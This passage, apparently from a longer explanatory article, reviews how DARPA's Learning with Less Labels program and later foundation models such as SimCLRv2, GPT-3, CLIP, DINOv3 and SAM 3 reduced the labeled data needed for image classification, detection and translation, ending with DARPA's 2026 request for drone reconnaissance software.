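On Pascal VOC, a 20-class detection benchmark, UniT scored an mAP of 75.6% on five classes for which it had no boxes. The best few-shot detector scored 39.8% with one box per class, and a detector with all the boxes scored 84.7%. The researchers acknowledged that the comparison with the few-shot detector was unequal, because only UniT had image-level labels for those five classes. They therefore ran another comparison with a fixed labeling budget, in which one box counted as much as seven image-level labels. With a budget worth ten boxes per class, UniT scored 59.0% using only image-level labels, while the few-shot detector scored 52.8% using only boxes. Splitting the budget evenly between the two kinds of label gave 54.0%. With a budget of one box per class, UniT was ahead on two of three sets of classes. DARPA's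 detection targets counted labels without giving boxes more weight than image-level labels.

### The official tests

All of these results come from the researchers' own experiments. IBM's final report, *LATERAL* (Arbelle, Blackwood and colleagues, 2023), appears to be the most detailed public account of the official evaluations. IBM's contract ran from August 2019 to May 2023 and its team built systems for three phases, so LwLL outlasted the two phases and 36 months DARPA had planned.

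IBM entered image classification, object detection and translation. When the program began, the leading approach to few-shot learning was meta-learning, which trains a model on many small practice tasks so that it learns new ones quickly. IBM tested it on medical, aerial and agricultural images and found that simple fine-tuning beat it by an average of 12.8 percentage points. The team then concentrated on pretraining. Its final classifier combined four models, three of which continued self-supervised training on the task's own images, much like LAVA. The fourth had trained on artificial images from a graphics simulator. While labels were very scarce, the system left these models unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on top of each. Later it picked the best two candidates and fine-tuned them fully.

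The biggest improvement was in translation. IBM had trained its Phase 2 system only on translated sentence pairs, and the system did badly on Sinhala in practice tests because none of the permitted datasets included a closely related language. In Phase 3 the team started from mBART-50, a model pretrained on untranslated text in 50 languages, including Sinhala. The score rose by more than 27 BLEU points on average in the early rounds of the first stage. One official task turned out to involve Hungarian, which mBART-50 did not cover, and IBM's system scored below JPL's baseline system on that task at some label budgets.

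Active learning seems to have mattered less than DARPA expected. IBM's translation system, like LEARN by default, chose what to label at random.

Arbelle and colleagues wrote that they had the best results of any team at many of the label budgets. This is hard to check because they published their official scores only as plots, and DARPA does not appear to have released a table of every team's scores. It is therefore unclear whether any team met the 2018 targets in an official test.

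Only the published ImageNet classification results can be roughly compared with those targets, because the detection and translation results are on other datasets. LAVA reached 69.3% accuracy with about 12,800 labels and 76.4% with about 128,000, while DARPA's final target was 97% with 1,000. That target almost certainly allowed five guesses per image, and LAVA had only one. A fairer comparison is with the 2017 winning team's best single model, which reached about 81% on its first guess after training with all the labels. LAVA was about five points below that with a tenth of the labels and about twelve points below with a hundredth.

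## How foundation models changed the question

In 2022, LAVA scored 69.3% on ImageNet with 1% of the labels. Researchers outside the program had already reached 73.9% with the same number of labels in 2020, about a year after the LwLL teams started work (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, *Big Self-Supervised Models are Strong Semi-Supervised Learners*). Between May 2020 and March 2021, OpenAI presented two models that could take on a new task with a handful of examples or none.

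### Larger models, fewer labels

Chen and colleagues, who worked at Google, called their method SimCLRv2. It begins with self-supervised pretraining on ImageNet's pictures. The training program makes two altered copies of each picture by cropping, recoloring and blurring it, and the network turns each copy into a list of numbers, z. For two copies i and j of the same picture, training reduces this quantity:

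−log [ exp(sim(z_i, z_j)/τ) / Σ_k exp(sim(z_i, z_k)/τ) ]

Here sim is the similarity of two lists, the sum covers every copy in the batch except i, and τ controls how much small differences in similarity matter. The fraction is close to 1 if the network can pick out copy j from more than 8,000 candidates, which it can do only by detecting features that remain after the cropping and recoloring.

The researchers then fine-tuned the network on 12,811 labeled pictures, fewer than 13 per class. Finally, they had it predict labels for the unlabeled pictures and trained a second network, the student, to match those predictions.

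The size of the network mattered much more when labels were scarce. After fine-tuning on 1% of the labels, a standard network called ResNet-50 scored 57.9%, and one with 33 times as many parameters scored 74.9%. When the researchers trained the same two networks in the ordinary way, on all the labels, the gap was only four points. Many people would have expected size to help less with few labels, since a large network can more easily memorize a small set of examples.

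With the final step, the large network reached 76.6%, matching an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on all 1.28 million labels. It used a hundredth of the labels but required a much bigger network and pretraining on 128 of Google's specialized chips. The 73.9% came from a ResNet-50 student that had learned from a larger network, an advantage LAVA didn't have.

### Examples in the prompt

Unlike SimCLRv2, GPT-3 did not have to be fine-tuned for each task. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) described it as a language model with 175 billion parameters, trained to predict the next word of text that came mostly from the web. To give it a task, a user writes a few solved examples, such as English sentences with their French translations, followed by an unsolved one. The model answers by continuing the text. Brown and colleagues called this *in-context learning*.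 The model's parameters don't change, so it doesn't retain the examples when the user starts a new prompt.

GPT-3's prompt had room for about 10 to 100 examples, while fine-tuning a language model typically took thousands to hundreds of thousands. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with only an instruction, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with as many as would fit. The last score was higher than that of any fine-tuned model that also had to answer from memory. GPT-3 did poorly on some other tests, including one of whether one sentence follows from another.

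The examples can't have taught GPT-3 much trivia, because knowing the answer to one question rarely helps with the next. More likely, they showed it what kind of answer to give, and the facts came from pretraining. Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or recognizes one from its training. For users, the difference matters mainly when nobody has written about the task.

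### Captions in place of labels

CLIP did something similar for pictures. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million pictures from the internet with their accompanying text. They trained two networks, one for pictures and one for text, to produce lists of numbers that could be compared. Each training batch had 32,768 pictures and their texts, giving about a billion possible pairings. Training made the lists for the 32,768 true pairs more similar and the lists for all other pairings less similar, using a loss much like SimCLRv2's.

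To classify a picture, CLIP uses its text network to turn a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a tank," into a list of numbers. It then picks the phrase whose list is most similar to the picture's. A user can add a class by typing its name. This method, called *zero-shot* classification, needs no labeled examples from the target task.

CLIP scored 76.2% on ImageNet without training on any of its labels. Its top-5 accuracy was 95%, two points short of the 97% that DARPA wanted from 1,000 labels. DARPA might have hesitated to approve CLIP for an LwLL test, though, because OpenAI released the model without the 400 million image-text pairs used to train it. Radford and colleagues also acknowledged that, while developing CLIP, they repeatedly checked their progress on validation sets, which often had thousands of labeled examples.

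They also measured how many labeled examples a class name could replace. On average over 20 datasets, zero-shot CLIP matched a simple classifier trained on CLIP's image features with four labels per class. A name can be more useful than an example because a photograph of a motorbike may also show a rider and a road, and nothing in the photograph indicates which of them is the class. The number of labels needed to match zero-shot CLIP ranged from less than one per class to 184, with a median of 5.4, and was lowest for EuroSAT, a set of satellite images. CLIP was also weak at finding tumors in lymph node images and close to chance at judging the distance to the nearest car.

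CLIP scored 88% on handwritten digits, lower than a very simple classifier trained on the raw pixels, and the researchers found almost no similar images in its pretraining data. They concluded that CLIP works around deep learning's poor data efficiency, rather than fixing it, by using a source of supervision that can grow to hundreds of millions of examples. Its training would take 405 years at one image per second.

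### Choosing what to label

In *On the Marginal Benefit of Active Learning* (2020), Chan, Li and Oymak tested whether active learning still helped once a system was making good use of its unlabeled pictures. They compared random choice with Core-Set, which spreads its label requests so that every picture is near a labeled one, and VAAL, which picks pictures that differ from those already labeled. The table gives percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, with 250 labels.

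| Training method | Random | Core-Set | VAAL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labels only | 40.9 | 43.0 | 44.4 |
| Self-supervised pretraining, labels only | 76.7 | 77.4 | 77.5 |
| Self-supervised pretraining and FixMatch | 94.9 | 94.5 | 94.6 |

Careful selection brought no benefit when combined with FixMatch, the pseudo-labeling method that TAGLETS also used. Results were similar on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. Chan and colleagues attributed this to the altered copies used in both pretraining and FixMatch, which already provide most of what an extra well-chosen label would add.

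The finding fits IBM's and Kitware's use of random selection, but it may not carry over to military images. Both CIFAR datasets have the same number of pictures in every class, so a random sample will usually include every class. If a vehicle appears in one of every 10,000 surveillance photographs, 250 random label requests will almost certainly miss it. The experiment also gave the selection methods two or three labels per class to start with, which was half the budget in the smallest CIFAR-10 test.

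### What counts as a label?

Researchers disagree about what foundation models achieved. Some think the problem DARPA described is largely solved, because a new task now needs almost no new labels, and those are the labels a user has to pay for. Brown and colleagues similarly argued that the range of useful language tasks is so wide that collecting a dataset for each is impractical, however good the resulting models are. LwLL's rules similarly counted the new labels used for each task.

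The opposing view is that people still do the labeling, only earlier and under other names. A caption is a person's description of a picture, even if nobody wrote it to train a model. Radford and colleagues noted that four earlier papers all presented methods for learning from text paired with pictures, but described them variously as unsupervised, self-supervised, weakly supervised and supervised. Developers also train chat models on people's judgments of which answer is better. TAGLETS and LAVA were early examples of the same shift, using ImageNet's existing labels and class names in place of new labels.

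Even a model trained without captions can benefit from earlier labeling. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes a vision model of the same name from Meta. It was trained with a descendant of the self-supervised method in LAVA, on about 1.7 billion pictures selected from 17 billion on Instagram. The researchers didn't use labels in this training, but they did use labeled datasets to help choose the training pictures. They added pictures resembling those in chosen datasets, and a tenth of the training batches consisted only of ImageNet pictures. In a shorter trial run, a model trained on this mixture scored 87.0% on a test of plant and animal species, compared with 70.1% for one trained on unselected Instagram pictures. An automatic selection method that only balanced the kinds of picture gave a score of 81.3%, so most of the improvement did not depend on the chosen datasets.

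Models now produce some of the training labels too. In *LLMDet*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on 1.12 million pictures with long captions. A vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text as input, wrote more than half of the captions. For some of the pictures, another detector also drew the boxes. These labels cost very little, but the models that produced them had learned from text and boxes made by people.

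The tests may also be too easy. If the test pictures were in the pretraining data, a zero-shot score partly measures memory. Radford and colleagues looked for duplicates in 35 datasets and found a median overlap of 2.2%, which rarely changed overall accuracy by more than 0.1 points. But even without duplicates, the pretraining data can contain other pictures of the same classes. If a model has already seen a million captioned dogs, a new dataset of dogs doesn't test how it handles a new class.

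*Open-vocabulary vs. Closed-set* (2024) tests how much this matters. The researchers sorted 35 detection datasets by how well CLIP could name their objects. The easiest group has common things such as pets and vehicles, and the hardest includes blood cells and sign language hand shapes. They then fine-tuned several detectors on three images per class. Scores are average precision in percent.

| Detector | Easy to name | Intermediate | Hard to name |
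| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DyHead, no language | 39.2 | 33.9 | 39.7 |
| GLIP(A), uses class names | 44.6 | 37.1 | 39.2 |
| GLIP, also trained on captions | 50.4 | 39.6 | 34.9 |

Language improved detection by five points on common objects but didn't help on the hardest group, where millions of additional captioned images seem to have made the detector worse. The images may not be the cause, because GLIP also combines text and images differently from GLIP(A). CLIP's accuracy is also an imperfect measure of how easily people can describe an object, since it is low for anything rare on the web. This flaw matters less for an analyst looking for a new vehicle, which would be rare on the web too.

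The first view therefore seems right for objects that many people have photographed and described. For other objects, the supervision that a zero-shot model depends on may not exist, in which case someone has to supply it.

### Where labels are still needed

Recent models have widened the range of tasks that need few new labels. Long training kept improving DINOv3's classification but made the model worse at identifying which parts of a picture belong together. Its developers fixed this by keeping the similarities between patches of a picture close to those in an earlier copy of the model. A detector built on the finished model, without changing it, reached an mAP of 66.1% on COCO, ahead of specialized systems. The detector still had to learn from labeled boxes. According to Meta's *Introducing DINOv3*, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which ran the LwLL test server, uses DINO models in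 robots for exploring Mars.

SAM 3, also from Meta, can detect objects without newly labeled boxes. A user types a short phrase such as "yellow school bus", and the model outlines every matching object in a picture or video. It estimates separately whether the object is present at all and where it might be, then multiplies the two scores. In *SAM 3*, Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025) tested the model on two collections of detection datasets, first with only the class names and then after fine-tuning on ten examples per class. ODinW13 has 13 datasets, mostly of common objects, and Roboflow100-VL has 100, including medical scans, aerial photographs and factory images. The table gives average mAP in percent.

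| Model | ODinW13, names only | ODinW13, 10-shot | Roboflow100-VL, names only | Roboflow100-VL, 10-shot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAM 3 | 61.0 | 71.8 | 15.2 | 36.5 |
| Grounding DINO (small version) | 49.7 | not given | 15.7 | 33.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.7 | not given | 11.6 | 9.8 |

On ODinW13, SAM 3 achieves most of its 10-shot score when given only the class names. On Roboflow100-VL, it scores poorly without labels, and ten examples per class more than double its score, to 36.5%. The Roboflow100-VL datasets average between five and six classes, so this takes about 56 labels per dataset, within DARPA's limit of 100 for adapting a detector. The score is well below the 80% DARPA wanted, although the newer benchmark also requires boxes that fit more tightly.

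For the *Roboflow100-VL* benchmark, Robicheaux, Popov and colleagues (2025) chose datasets that a model could not solve from class names. Some names are acronyms or scientific terms, and others depend on context, like "block" in volleyball. On difficult medical datasets, Grounding DINO and the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL scored below 2% without examples. Because the datasets were chosen this way, the low scores show that such tasks exist, but not how common they are.

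Fine-tuning also worked better than putting examples in the prompt, as GPT-3's users do. Gemini's score fell when it was given examples. The metric may partly explain Gemini's low scores, because mAP depends on ranking boxes by confidence, and Robicheaux and colleagues pointed out that general models like Gemini don't report a confidence for each box. The models date from 2025, and Google has since replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro.

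Newer releases have not been aimed at this weakness. In March 2026, Meta announced *SAM 3.1* (2026), an update that doubles the speed on videos with a moderate number of objects. In the same announcement, Meta acknowledges that SAM 3 performs poorly on specialist terms such as "platelet" unless someone fine-tunes it on a small labeled set. Ranzinger, Heinrich and colleagues (2026), in *C-RADIOv4 (Tech Report)*, trained a single model to imitate DINOv3, SAM 3 and SigLIP2, a model similar to CLIP. That makes the labels even harder to count, because the new model depends indirectly on any captions and outlines used to train the other three.

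SAM 3 itself took a lot of labeling. Its main training set has 52 million outlines for 4 million different phrases. At first, people checked outlines that a model proposed. Carion and colleagues then used those decisions to train AI checkers, which roughly doubled the rate of labeling and left the difficult cases to people.

The same system may reduce the need for labels in a new field. The researchers withheld all food and drink images from SAM 3 and the AI checkers, then had the two label such images without human help. With enough of these images, a model trained on them matched one trained on labels that people had helped to make. Labels from SAM 3 without the checkers were much less useful, which is the old weakness of pseudo-labels. However, food is common on the web, and the method is harder to start on infrared images or blood cells, where SAM 3's first guesses are poor.

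### What DARPA asked for in 2026

On August 5, 2026, DARPA published *Semantically-Aware ISR* (intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance), a request for small companies to build software for reconnaissance drones. The software is mainly meant to save bandwidth. It should cut the video data a drone transmits by at least 90% while keeping what the operator needs. But the request also describes many of the same obstacles that LwLL addressed.

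The smallest of these drones have only a few watts for computing, which DARPA wrote is too little to run large vision-language models or conventional deep-learning trackers. It also called them fragile under domain shift and when data are scarce, as they are for rare threats. DARPA gave no measurements, and an agency requesting proposals has reason to stress the shortcomings of existing technology. But its claim about fragility is consistent with the results on Roboflow100-VL.

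Power is probably the easier of the two problems. A large model on the ground can label pictures to train a small one for the drone, as Chen and colleagues did with their student network. Siméoni and colleagues also made smaller versions of DINOv3 for limited hardware. But if the large model does not recognize the threat, the small one will learn its mistakes.

Under the request, an operator should be able to describe a vague task in ordinary language, such as looking for signs of hostile staging along a ridgeline, and the drone should carry it out without retraining for the mission. DARPA's goal is at least six such tasks that can't be reduced to a fixed list of objects, with at least two kept secret until the day of the test. Unlike LwLL's targets, the request does not set a label budget.
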